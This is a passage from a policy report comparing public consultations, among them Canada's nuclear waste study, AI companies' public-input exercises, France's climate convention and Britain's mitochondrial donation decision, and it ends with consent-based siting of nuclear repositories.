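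Participants wanted safety above all, and the think-tank grouped the rest of what they said under six values:

- Responsibility: the generation that used the electricity should deal with the waste and pay for it.
- Adaptability: later generations should be able to reach the fuel and apply better methods.
- Stewardship: Canada should use resources carefully and produce less waste.
- Accountability and transparency: governments and industry should explain their decisions and disclose their finances.
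- Knowledge: the country should invest in research and keep the public informed.
- Inclusion: citizens, experts and affected communities should all have a part in decisions.

The participants were surprised and upset that Canada had built reactors without a long-term plan for the waste. They had little trust in government or industry, and asked for an independent watchdog that included citizens.

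The participants did not judge the three methods in the Act, because the organisers thought one day was too short for that and wanted to concentrate on values. This was a reasonable use of the time, but it left the NWMO with a great deal of discretion, because a skilled writer could have used the list of values to justify any of the three methods. For example, somebody who stresses responsibility may want to bury the waste soon, while somebody who stresses adaptability may want to keep it accessible.

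### The Indigenous dialogues

Indigenous communities live across much of the Canadian Shield, where AECL wanted to put the repository. The NWMO therefore paid national, regional and local Indigenous organisations to design and run their own dialogues. The NWMO (2005) reported that 2,500 people took part. Its president, Dowdeswell (2005), reported in *The Continuing Quest* that participants had stressed planning over very long periods.

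The NWMO Advisory Council (2005) thought this work had started slowly and blamed the three-year deadline, which it said left too little time for Indigenous ways of reaching agreement. It would have liked earlier agreements with communities on the Canadian Shield. Participants in a round table held by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more critical and thought the draft report represented Indigenous people poorly.

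*Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level* (Landström 2012) summarises a more serious criticism by the researcher Anna Stanley. Residents of Serpent River First Nation had told the NWMO about damage to their health and land after decades of uranium mining. Stanley found that the NWMO left these experiences out when it described waste management as part of an industry that benefited all Canadians. She also argued that the NWMO presented Indigenous knowledge as supporting deep disposal, although accounts of the meetings showed irreconcilable differences. If she is right, Indigenous organisations ran the meetings but did not control the conclusions, because the NWMO wrote the report.

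### Adaptive Phased Management

A team of specialists turned the public's concerns into eight objectives, including fairness, security and adaptability, and compared the three methods against them. Storage at the reactors would avoid transport and keep the waste near people who knew how to handle it, but somebody would have to maintain several sites, all close to important bodies of water, for thousands of years. Central storage would need the same care, but at a site chosen for the purpose. A deep repository would need little or no care once closed, but nobody could prove in advance that it would work for thousands of years, and retrieving the waste would become difficult and dangerous.

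The NWMO then proposed a fourth approach, Adaptive Phased Management, in its draft report *Choosing a Way Forward* (2005). The waste would move to a deep repository in stages. For about 30 years it would stay at the reactors while the NWMO found a central site in a willing community. Over the next 30 years or so, engineers would test the rock in an underground laboratory, and the waste could move to a shallow store at the site if that seemed useful. It would then go into the repository, where people would monitor it and could still retrieve it until a future society decided to close the tunnels.

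When the draft came out in May 2005, the NWMO's president expected further meetings to change the timetable and stages but not the fundamental approach, according to Electricity Forum's *Federal review urges 24 billion dollar underground radioactive waste mausoleum*. By the time the final report came out in November, more than 18,000 people had contributed to the study in some way, though many public meetings had drawn only a few dozen. The government adopted the plan in June 2007, according to NWMO's *Selecting Canada's plan for used nuclear fuel*.

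### Did the dialogue change the plan or repackage it?

After three years of dialogue, the NWMO recommended burying the waste in deep rock, as AECL had wanted. Durant, in *Strategic Action in Nuclear Waste Disposal*, called this "strategic adaptation", in which an organisation makes enough visible changes to appear responsive while securing the option it preferred all along. He borrowed the idea from a study of Sweden's nuclear waste company.

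Durant's main complaint was that the public had no part in framing the problem. The NWMO, whose members were all waste owners, decided which questions were technical and which were social, and kept the future of nuclear power out of the study. Durant also pointed out that adaptability was a late addition. In its September 2004 discussion document, the NWMO did not include monitoring or retrieval in any of the approaches. It gave flexibility little weight because permanent disposal would reduce the need for it, but eight months later flexibility was the plan's main selling point.

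The best reply is that the changes were substantial. Two of the public's main objections at the Seaborn hearings were that AECL's design did not provide for monitoring or retrieval. The new plan provided for both, and it left the decision to close the repository to people who would have watched it work for decades. Durant himself accepted that the plan adopted important public demands. Its lateness also has more than one possible explanation. The think-tank published its report on the 462 citizens in July 2004, so the NWMO may have changed its mind as it absorbed their answers. It may equally have realised that nobody would accept burial without a way to retrieve the waste.

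Even if the changes were real, they may have had little to do with the NWMO's own dialogue. People had asked for monitoring and retrieval in 1996 and 1997, in front of a panel that the industry didn't control. The NWMO could have read the panel's report and added both features without consulting anybody. The Canadian public probably had more effect by helping to block AECL's plan in 1998 than by stating its values in 2004.

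The Advisory Council concluded that the process had been fair and balanced within the limits set by law. But the NWMO's board had appointed the council, which advised the organisation throughout on a "no surprises" basis and supplied wording for parts of the final report. The council was in effect assessing work it had helped to do, so its criticisms carry more weight than its praise. The council wanted the board to include people from outside the industry, and it thought the NWMO had been premature in treating sedimentary rock as equal to the much better studied rock of the Shield.

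Internal papers from 2002 and 2003 could settle more of the dispute if they show whether the NWMO's directors ever considered recommending permanent storage. An independent team could also write its own recommendation from the answers citizens gave. If that team also chose staged burial, the industry's control of the study would matter less than Durant feared.

The best test of the concessions is whether they last once they become expensive. The council suggested one such test in 2005, when it said the NWMO might reasonably drop the shallow store, but only after proper public engagement and a full study of the reasons. Landström noticed that by 2009 the NWMO was describing the whole plan as a programme to build a deep repository, and she wondered whether this was "mission creep". The new description is weak evidence of that, since a deep repository was already the declared end point in 2005.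 The real test of retrievability will come when the repository is full and its owners could save money by closing it.

### What AI companies have asked

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run the main exercises of this kind on AI:

| Exercise | Question | Participants | Change in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 American adults | One added principle, on disability |
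| Anthropic, December 2025 | What do you hope for from AI, and what do you fear? | 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude | None named in the published results |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | How could the public help decide what AI systems should do? | Ten research teams, which found their own participants | None directly |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Which of several answers from a chatbot is best? | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Revisions to its rules for models |
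| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | How should chatbots advise people and treat their data? | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | None that outsiders can trace |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2024 | How should AI agents behave, and how much should they remember? | About 900 people in five countries, including India and Nigeria | None that outsiders can trace |

#### Anthropic

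Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model judge possible answers against written principles, which the company calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let members of the public write one. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software groups people who vote alike, so the organisers could pick statements that were popular in every group.

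The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers still decided which statements to remove as irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones, and rewrote the rest as instructions that a model could use in training.

Anthropic then tested both versions, which the NWMO could not do, by training one small model on the public's constitution and a similar one on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics and showed similar political leanings, but the public's model was less biased on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Even so, Anthropic did not use the public's constitution in its main product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise,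 that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, on which it sought comments from outside experts and from Claude.

Anthropic's second exercise was far larger. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of Claude, a method Landemore would like to adapt for her proposed worldwide consultation. Users in 159 countries answered, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what people most wanted AI to do for them, whether it had helped with that yet, and how its development might go against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into themes. Many people hoped to do better work or to have more time for their families. The most common worry, raised by about 27 per cent, was that AI is unreliable, while about 22 per cent mentioned jobs and the economy.

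Interviews let people explain their views, which a vote on Polis does not. But the participants were customers who volunteered, and people who refuse to use AI had no chance to answer. A large number of replies does not correct for this, as with the *GM Nation?* questionnaires. Anthropic also supplied the interviewer, the analyst and the product under discussion, whereas the NWMO at least had an outside think-tank report what its 462 citizens said.

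#### OpenAI

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The company suggested questions about how models should behave, such as whether they should give medical advice, and said the results would not bind it for the time being. One team asked representative groups of Americans to develop policies for chatbots on medical advice, vaccines and wars, and found wording that large majorities across the political spectrum supported. Overall, the grants produced more methods than decisions. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team to build public input into its models.

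That work led to a survey in 2025 about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Participants read requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and gave their reasons. OpenAI used a model to check whether the answers they preferred also fit the Spec best. OpenAI found broad agreement, and used the disagreements to draft changes to the text.

OpenAI published its decisions on these proposals. It adopted several and put off a decision on erotica for adults, which it said needed more work. It rejected a proposal to let models write political material tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass manipulation. This is a better account of how public input was used than many governments give. Yet OpenAI wrote the requests that people saw, and a change to the Model Spec affects users only as far as the models follow it.

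#### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run deliberative polls that Meta calls Community Forums. Participants answered a survey before and after reading briefing material reviewed by outside experts, talking online in small groups and questioning specialists. Of all the company exercises, these gave people the most opportunity to learn about the subject before reaching a view.

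In 2023 majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use someone's past conversations to improve its answers, as long as the person knew, and they accepted chatbots that seem human on much the same terms. Participants in 2024 also supported agents that remember and adapt to their users, provided that users stay informed and in control. Citizens' panels usually set conditions of this kind. The conditions also suit a company that wants to personalise its products, since Meta can meet a demand for disclosure with a notice on the screen. Stanford's involvement makes it unlikely that anyone distorted the answers, but it is less reassuring about the choice of questions, and Stanford had no power over what Meta did next.

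### What the Canadian law added

The NWMO had to consult the public, while an AI company can stop consulting whenever it chooses. Parliament also required the NWMO to consider three methods, including two that would have kept the waste above ground or near the surface. No outsider has told Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta which options to put to the public. The NWMO had to deliver its study by a deadline to a minister who could reject it as inadequate. In the AI exercises, each company decides for itself how and when to act on what the public tells it.

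An AI company can act on a consultation by retraining a model within months, while Canadians will wait decades to see whether the NWMO keeps its promises. Outsiders can also check some of the results by comparing versions of the Model Spec. But the companies chose to publish this material, and they might have kept a less favourable result private. A law could require them to announce the question in advance, release the answers and explain each refusal to follow them, while leaving the conclusions to the companies.

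None of these exercises asked people how fast AI should advance or whether companies should pause training stronger models. Participants in Anthropic's interviews could have raised the subject themselves, but the 2023 exercise asked only for rules for a chatbot, so a proposal to stop building better chatbots would have been off topic.

The NWMO left out the equivalent question, whether Canada should go on producing nuclear waste. Many of the 462 citizens still wanted to discuss the country's whole energy supply, and the Sierra Club's round table urged Parliament to reject the plan because it separated the waste from the reactors that produced it. The Advisory Council warned that the plan was not a "green light" for more nuclear power. The NWMO had a good excuse, since the Act gave it no authority over energy policy. AI companies do decide how fast to train new models, so they could put the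 question to the public. They have an obvious reason not to, because the answer might cost them far more than a new rule for a chatbot would.

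## How often recommendations become policy

Governments that consult the public usually decide for themselves which answers to act on, as AI companies do. Uptake is the share of a consultation's recommendations that the decision-maker adopts. Influence is the part of uptake that would not have happened without the consultation. Suppose a panel on AI makes 100 proposals and the government adopts 50, but officials had already planned 35 of those. Uptake is 50 per cent, and influence is at most 15 per cent. Influence could be lower, because campaigners or a court ruling might have led ministers to adopt some of the other 15 anyway.

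Governments like to report uptake, which is the larger number. Critics often argue about influence, which nobody can observe directly.

### What the counts show

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has the largest collection of cases. Its 2020 report drew on 289 cases, according to Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave*, and the 2023 version of the collection has more than 700, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database*. The collection includes only cases that a public authority commissioned and in which randomly selected people deliberated for at least a day.

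For its 2020 report, the OECD had information on implementation for only 55 cases. In 76 per cent of these, the authority had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 per cent it had carried out none. But authorities that adopt a lot of advice have more reason to publish the fact. The OECD's figure is compatible with almost any view of how governments treat panels, because the share of authorities that carried out more than half could, across all cases, be anywhere from about 15 per cent, if none of the cases without information passed that mark, to about 96 per cent, if all of them did.

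Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, avoided much of this problem by choosing their cases before they knew the results. They drew 40 exercises held between 2007 and 2011 from lists of local participation exercises in three Spanish regions, Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. They made sure to include large and small towns and several types of exercise, and found records for 39 of the 40. Some were open to everyone, so the results cover more than citizens' panels. The researchers took at most 20 proposals from each exercise, picked at regular intervals down the list, for a total of 611.

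In 2014 the researchers investigated what had happened to each proposal, using official documents, press reports, participants' blogs and 162 interviews. They did not count a council's promise to act as implementation, and they excluded proposals on which important informants contradicted each other.

Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils had fully implemented 36 per cent, changed or only partly implemented 32 per cent, and rejected or abandoned about 32 per cent. The middle group varies widely, including programmes that a council started and then gave up, and an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got only at weekends.

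The researchers then estimated how the chance of full implementation depended on the proposal and on the exercise it came from:

| Feature | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Fits the council's existing practice | 42% | 26% |
| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Money available from outside the council | 49% | 31% |
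| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of the three) | 45% | 24% |
| Participatory budgeting, in which residents allocate money already set aside | 51% | 30% |

A town's size, its wealth and its experience of consultation made no detectable difference.

In the model, each feature multiplies the odds of full implementation by a fixed amount. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. By the model's coefficients, the odds are about 54 times higher for a free proposal that fits current practice and has strong support inside the town hall than for an expensive one that challenges current practice and lacks such support. If the first had a 60 per cent chance of full implementation, the second would have a chance of about 3 per cent. Few real proposals are at either extreme, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that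 an average uptake of 36 per cent reveals little about any particular proposal.

The effect of internal support may be smaller than it looks. Researchers relied heavily on interviews held three to seven years after the exercise, and some officials may have wrongly remembered supporting proposals that went ahead. Font and colleagues also suspect that their figures are a little too favourable, because the worst-organised exercises were missing from the lists. Most of the proposals were also small and local.

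They conclude that councils listened selectively, and that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if the public had not asked for them. The public in Spain therefore probably had much less influence than the rate of adopted proposals suggests.

### France's 149 climate proposals

Two counts of the same proposals can differ widely, as the French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows. President Emmanuel Macron set it up in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against policies that many people thought unfair, including a fuel tax. Over nine months, 150 randomly chosen citizens considered how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way, and they voted for 149 measures. Macron had promised to send their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. He held back three,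 and the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* records that he committed to the other 146.

In early 2021 the French government said it had implemented 75 proposals and was implementing another 71, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. Together these match the 146 that Macron had promised. Less favourable assessments came from the consultancy Carbone 4 in *Climate law analysis*, Deliberative Democracy Digest in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, and the campaign group European Alternatives. The latest count is in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025).

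| Who counted | Adopted in full | Adopted in part, changed or under way | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Deliberative Democracy Digest | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| European Alternatives | 10% | – | – |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Everyone except the government agrees that France adopted between a tenth and a fifth of the proposals unchanged. The dispute is mostly about how much ministers can alter a proposal before it stops counting as the citizens' own. The government also counted work it had only begun, while some critics were judging a climate bill that parliament had not yet passed. Averchenkova and colleagues had the advantage of assessing the results several years later.

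Every count also gives the proposals equal weight, so a ban on advertising polluting products, which the government left out of its climate bill, counts no more than a minor adjustment to a subsidy. European Alternatives objects that the members had meant their measures to be applied together. William Aucant, one of the members, told DW that ministers "just picked what they wanted". Members' average marks for the government's response ranged from 3.4 out of 10 for housing to 4.1 for governance.

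The 2025 study reaches a more positive conclusion than most of the press coverage did. It found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. It also provides some evidence that the convention had influence. Several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention began, so ministries are unlikely to have been planning them already. The study's publisher, a network that promotes knowledge about climate assemblies, had some interest in finding an effect, but the study's figure for full adoption is still far below the government's.

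France may have done better than most countries. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from the British research centre CAST, finds that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence so far, perhaps because policy-making has no good place for their recommendations. Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reports on a study of 57 German citizens' councils that found only a marginal direct effect on laws and decisions, although the protest movement that commissioned the study had its own rival assembly. A paper in Pfeffer's thesis *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026) finds that assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, "but it's been rare".

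### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain's decision to allow mitochondrial donation is a case of very high uptake. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. To prevent this, doctors remove the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from a donor's egg or embryo and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo. The child then has DNA from three people, and newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies". A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

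British law allowed scientists to study these techniques but not to treat patients with them. In 2012 ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA used five methods at once. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, give the numbers, and Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, summarises the results:

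| Method | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, each meeting twice | About 30 recruited people in each city | General support, depending on safety |
| Survey | 979 people, chosen to match the population | More than half positive |
| Two open meetings | 92 people, many already involved in the issue | Strong support at one of the meetings |
| Patient group | 7 people affected by mitochondrial disease | Support, with the choice left to families |
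| Open questionnaire | 1,836 people and organisations | More against than in favour |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in only one method, which was open to anyone and required no discussion. In *GM Nation?*, responses to the open questionnaires were also much more hostile than responses to the survey.

Campaigners against the techniques thought the open questionnaire should have counted for more. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting its data. They pointed out that 502 of the 1,235 people who answered the main question called the techniques unacceptable, while 349 accepted both and 106 accepted them with reservations. They called this a majority against, but only 41 per cent were opposed, while 37 per cent were broadly in favour. Adding the letters and emails that didn't follow the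 questionnaire, about 300 of which were hostile, raises opposition to about 46 per cent. Since the respondents had selected themselves, neither figure is a good estimate of public opinion.

Another campaign group, Human Genetics Alert, argued more persuasively that the HFEA had treated the online questionnaire as the centrepiece of earlier consultations. The HFEA had good statistical reasons to give the questionnaire less weight this time, but a regulator that decides how much each method counts after seeing the answers can choose the result it prefers. It can avoid suspicion of doing so by publishing the weights beforehand.

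The other methods also had weaknesses. The survey opened with general questions about medical research, which may have put people in a favourable mood. Watermeyer and Rowe found its questions mostly neutral, but criticised the last one, which asked who should decide about treatment if Parliament changed the law and gave no way to say that Parliament should not change it. Cussins and Shanks report that the organisers dropped a reference to one study from the later workshops after it had worried earlier participants. The HFEA admitted in its report that some people's trust in the techniques' safety was "relatively fragile, and easily disrupted by new information".

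Even so, the HFEA had made some effort to be fair. Its oversight group included Josephine Quintavalle, a prominent opponent of manipulating embryos. Gene Rowe, who had criticised much of *GM Nation?*, and his co-author judged the workshops "highly successful", although the HFEA and its co-funder also paid for the evaluation.

#### From the consultation to the clinic

In March 2013 the HFEA advised ministers that the public generally supported the techniques if they were safe enough and properly regulated. It attached conditions, which the charity Progress Educational Trust listed at the time. Clinics should use the techniques only against serious mitochondrial disease, and the HFEA should at first approve each case separately. The law should permit no other change that children could inherit, to reassure people who feared that allowing these techniques would "open the door" to less desirable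 ones.

The government largely accepted this advice within months and consulted again in 2014 on draft regulations. It wanted comments on how to permit the treatment, but four out of five of the 1,857 responses were simply for or against the principle, according to the official outcome page, *Serious mitochondrial disease*. Ministers kept to their policy of permitting the treatment.

On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote. The Lords approved them three weeks later by 280 to 48. The HFEA waited for another scientific review, which was published on 30 November 2016 and recommended cautious use. The HFEA accepted that advice in December, gave a clinic in Newcastle the first licence in March 2017, and approved the first patients in 2018. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight children had been born after the treatment.

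#### Did the public change the decision?

Humphris-Bach calls the public's views "crucial" to the change in the law, but she worked for Sciencewise, which had helped to pay for the consultation. England's chief medical officer did cite the consultation's conclusion in June 2013, when she announced that the government would go ahead.

But MPs had already amended the law in 2008 so that a later government could permit mitochondrial replacement by regulation, according to *Mitochondria replacement* (Soubry, 2013), the health minister's statement to Parliament. Many scientists and patients' groups wanted the treatment, and officials estimated its benefit at £318 million over ten years. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, had also published a report on the ethics before the HFEA consulted the public. The draft regulations echoed many of that report's recommendations, according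 to the Council's *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*. Even the conditions may therefore have come more from experts than from the workshops.

The consultation probably made it easier for ministers to go ahead with a decision they already favoured. It gave MPs a reply to the charge that scientists were imposing the change on an unwilling country, which may have won a good many votes. If responses in the survey and workshops had been as hostile as those to the questionnaire, ministers might well have waited. In that sense the public had a chance to stop the change and didn't take it. A count of adopted recommendations would not distinguish this from the public having no influence.

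### Effects that a count misses

Goodin and Dryzek list several other ways in which panels affect politics, including testing whether the public will accept a plan. In 2002 a very large public meeting in New York considered six plans for rebuilding the World Trade Center site and rejected them all because they favoured office space over a memorial. The planners dropped the programme behind the plans within weeks. Uptake would be hard to calculate because the meeting produced few concrete recommendations. The meeting's influence is also uncertain, since other New Yorkers were just as critical and the planners later drifted back towards commercial priorities.

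Companies can also learn from public panels. In 1999, the chemical company Monsanto sent a representative to an Australian panel on GM food, where he treated the members as people who needed reassurance. They reacted with such hostility that he moved from his reserved seat to the balcony before they delivered their report. Monsanto then changed how it communicated with the public. In Denmark, the drug company Novo Nordisk rethought its research after a 1992 panel objected to engineering farm animals for intensive agriculture but approved of using genetic engineering against incurable diseases.

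Panels can also supply evidence for people who already want a policy. Advocates of renewable energy in Texas had argued for years that electricity customers would support it, but couldn't prove it. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies ran deliberative polls and found that their customers were willing to pay more for renewable energy. The companies began to invest in it, and in 1999 the state legislature required electricity sellers to get about 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009.

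A panel may help end a deadlock. When the health authority in Leicester, England, proposed to move heart and breast care out of one of the city's hospitals, 150,000 people signed a petition against it. A citizens' jury met for four days in March 2000 and agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care, but chose a different one. The authority accepted the jury's choice. One of its administrators said they would not have got through without the jury.

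Before a citizens' jury met to consider a deposit on bottles and cans, the premier of New South Wales reportedly promised the drinks industry that he would not introduce one, whatever the jury recommended.

#### Do outsiders accept a decision more readily?

Most people never hear of a citizens' panel, so whether it makes a decision more acceptable to them depends on what they think of it if they do hear. Researchers have tested this by describing the same decision to different people, with or without a panel's backing.

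In a 2023 study, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere reported an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was higher when a government consulted a panel and fully adopted its advice than when politicians decided by themselves. Support was lower when the government consulted a panel and then rejected its advice than when it had never consulted one.

The Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2019, after a large number of experiments on decision-making procedures. They found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended overwhelmingly on whether they liked the result, and far less on whether the procedure was fair. Respondents in these studies usually judge a short description, often of an imaginary case, whereas in real disputes opponents attack the panel itself. A panel's approval is therefore likely to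 win over some undecided people but few committed opponents. In Britain, for example, workshops' support for mitochondrial donation did not change the minds of those campaigning against it.

### Which AI recommendations governments are likely to adopt

Nobody appears to have tracked the recommendations of AI panels the way Font and colleagues tracked Spanish ones, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from other subjects. The Spanish and French results both suggest that governments prefer proposals that are cheap, specific, close to what they already do, and wanted by somebody inside the administration.

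Many demands from the existing AI panels meet that description. Telling people when they are dealing with a machine costs little, and the EU already requires it in many cases. Rules that leave final decisions to a human official often restate what a county or ministry says it already does. Training for workers is more expensive, but a labour ministry may already want money for it. Governments could therefore adopt many of these proposals even if the panels had almost no influence.

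Governments are more likely to drop or weaken proposals that impose costs on powerful companies, such as the Swiss assembly's proposed levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The French preference for incentives suggests that governments may replace mandatory audits with a voluntary code or a subsidy for firms that accept audits. This part of the forecast is less certain because it is based largely on one country's climate policy.

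Proposals that require other governments to agree face a further obstacle. The Conference on the Future of Europe brought together hundreds of randomly selected citizens with members of parliament, and ended in 2022 with far-reaching recommendations. Some of these required reopening the EU treaties, and *Consulting Citizens?* (Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký, 2026) reports that national governments have refused to do so. A British panel asked in 2023 for a global body to govern AI, which would need the consent of many more countries.

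In a country that hopes to lead in AI, a recommendation to slow the training of frontier models would face nearly every obstacle to becoming policy, because it would be expensive, contradict existing policy and need cooperation from abroad. Its chances would depend mainly on whether ministers had already begun to want a slowdown for other reasons. A panel could then give them evidence that the public would accept one, as the HFEA's consultation did for mitochondrial donation.

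Detailed recommendations should also be more likely to become policy, as they were in France. In Snohomish County, it would be easy to check whether the county had followed the proposal to stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, so the county would at least have to explain a refusal.

If governments lose support when they reject a panel's advice, as the Belgian experiment suggests, ministers have a reason to ask only about things they are prepared to do. More recommendations would then be adopted, but the public would have less influence. A ministry could show how much of its policy was already decided by publishing its existing plans for AI before the panel meets. Anyone could then see that officials had already planned 35 of the 50 proposals they adopted.

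## Local consent: nuclear waste sites and data centres

Since the 1980s, several countries have given communities the right to refuse a nuclear waste repository, often after failing to impose a site on a community. This is more power than any citizens' panel has had over a government. These countries' experience is relevant to data centres, where companies train and run AI models.

### How consent-based siting works

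Consent-based siting means choosing a place for a facility only where a community volunteers and may withdraw. The UK government's *Implementing geological disposal* (2018) sets out the procedure for finding a deep repository in England, which resembles those of other countries:

1. **Invitation.** The government announces that it is looking for a site. Anyone with an interest, such as a landowner, can propose an area.
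2. **Volunteering.** The proposer and Nuclear Waste Services, the state body in charge, inform the local councils and form a working group, which marks out a search area. To continue, they need a "community partnership" that at least one of the area's main councils agrees to join.
3. **Study.** Specialists examine what is already known about the area and then drill deep boreholes to test the rock.
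4. **Benefits.** The community gets up to £1 million a year for local projects, and up to £2.5 million a year if the search reaches the drilling stage.
5. **Right to withdraw.** The councils in the partnership can pull out at any time before the final test. If there are several, they must all agree.
6. **Final test of support.** Residents decide whether they are willing to host the repository. If they refuse, the search in their area ends. If they accept, Nuclear Waste Services can apply for permission to build.

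According to Nuclear Waste Services' *What is a Test of Public Support?*, a community considering a nuclear waste site gets only one final test of public support, and it loses its right to withdraw if the answer is yes. The test may be a referendum, a representative poll or a formal consultation. Anyone can respond to a formal consultation, so its result could easily differ from a poll's, as happened in *GM Nation?*, and whoever chooses the method may therefore determine the outcome.

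The word "volunteer" can also be misleading, because a single landowner can start the process and councils, not residents, decide whether to stay in it. Residents who object from the start may wait years to vote on it.

### Yucca Mountain: a site chosen by Congress

The United States compared several possible sites for nuclear waste before imposing one on Nevada. Under a 1982 law, the Department of Energy listed candidate sites and by 1986 had narrowed them to three, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In December 1987 Congress passed a new law, which Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill", telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. Congress thereby dropped the sites in Texas, the home state of the Speaker of the House, and Washington, the home state of the majority leader.

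Nevada had a right to object, but Congress could override it by a simple majority in each house. The governor objected in April 2002, and Congress overrode him in July. The state kept fighting in the courts and before the regulator, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration halted the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. The plan is still stalled, Owens (2026) reported in the Nature article *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle*.

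Yucca Mountain shows that a community or state without a binding veto may still be able to stop a project, but later and at much greater expense. A project can also succeed without a formal veto. In 1999 the United States opened a repository in the salt beds of New Mexico for waste from its nuclear weapons programme. The state had no veto there either, but leaders in the nearby mining town of Carlsbad had sought the project.

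### Finland and Sweden

Finland gave municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear facilities in 1987. Posiva, a company owned by Finnish nuclear power producers, later compared four municipalities in detail as possible nuclear waste sites. Surveys found majority support only in the two that already had nuclear power stations, and Posiva chose one of them, Eurajoki. The municipal council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and parliament approved the project by 159 to 3 the following year.

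The repository, Onkalo, lies about 430 metres underground. In April 2026 it was close to starting operations, according to *Bedrock of the Future* (Brooks and Liechtenstein, 2026), and in August Owens expected it to open by the end of the year. It can hold all the spent fuel that Finland's five reactors are likely to produce. Physics Today's *European Union nations grapple with nuclear waste storage* reports that the Finns have left open the possibility of retrieving the fuel.

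When Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, looked for places to drill in the 1970s and 1980s, protesters tried to stop it. Residents near the hill of Kynnefjäll kept watch around the clock for 20 years. In 1992 SKB changed its approach and wrote to every municipality in the country to ask for volunteers. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, let it carry out preliminary studies and then held local referendums on whether to continue. In Storuman 71 per cent voted no in 1995, and in Malå 54 per cent did in 1997.

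SKB then concentrated on municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Two, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, allowed detailed drilling and competed for the project. Both received money from the national waste fund to hire their own experts, so they did not have to rely on SKB's account of the risks. In 2009 they agreed with the industry on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, three-quarters of which would go to the municipality that was not chosen. SKB picked Östhammar later that year.

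In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve the repository without more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB supplied further research, Östhammar's council consented in 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022. SKB expects to start burying waste in the 2030s. The court's intervention delayed the project, but it showed residents that someone other than the company was checking the design.

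### Canada: consent first, approval later

In 2010 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) invited communities to host the deep repository it had recommended. Twenty-two came forward. The NWMO gradually ruled out places where the rock was unsuitable or lasting support seemed unlikely. It paid each community that took part in the assessments several hundred thousand dollars. By 2020 only two areas remained, South Bruce in southern Ontario and Ignace in north-western Ontario.

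South Bruce is close to one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, but only 51 per cent of voters in its October 2024 referendum supported hosting the repository. Ignace has no nuclear industry, yet 77 per cent of voters in its community vote that year were willing to host it. The town has about 1,200 people, and its agreement with the NWMO was worth about C$170 million over several decades.

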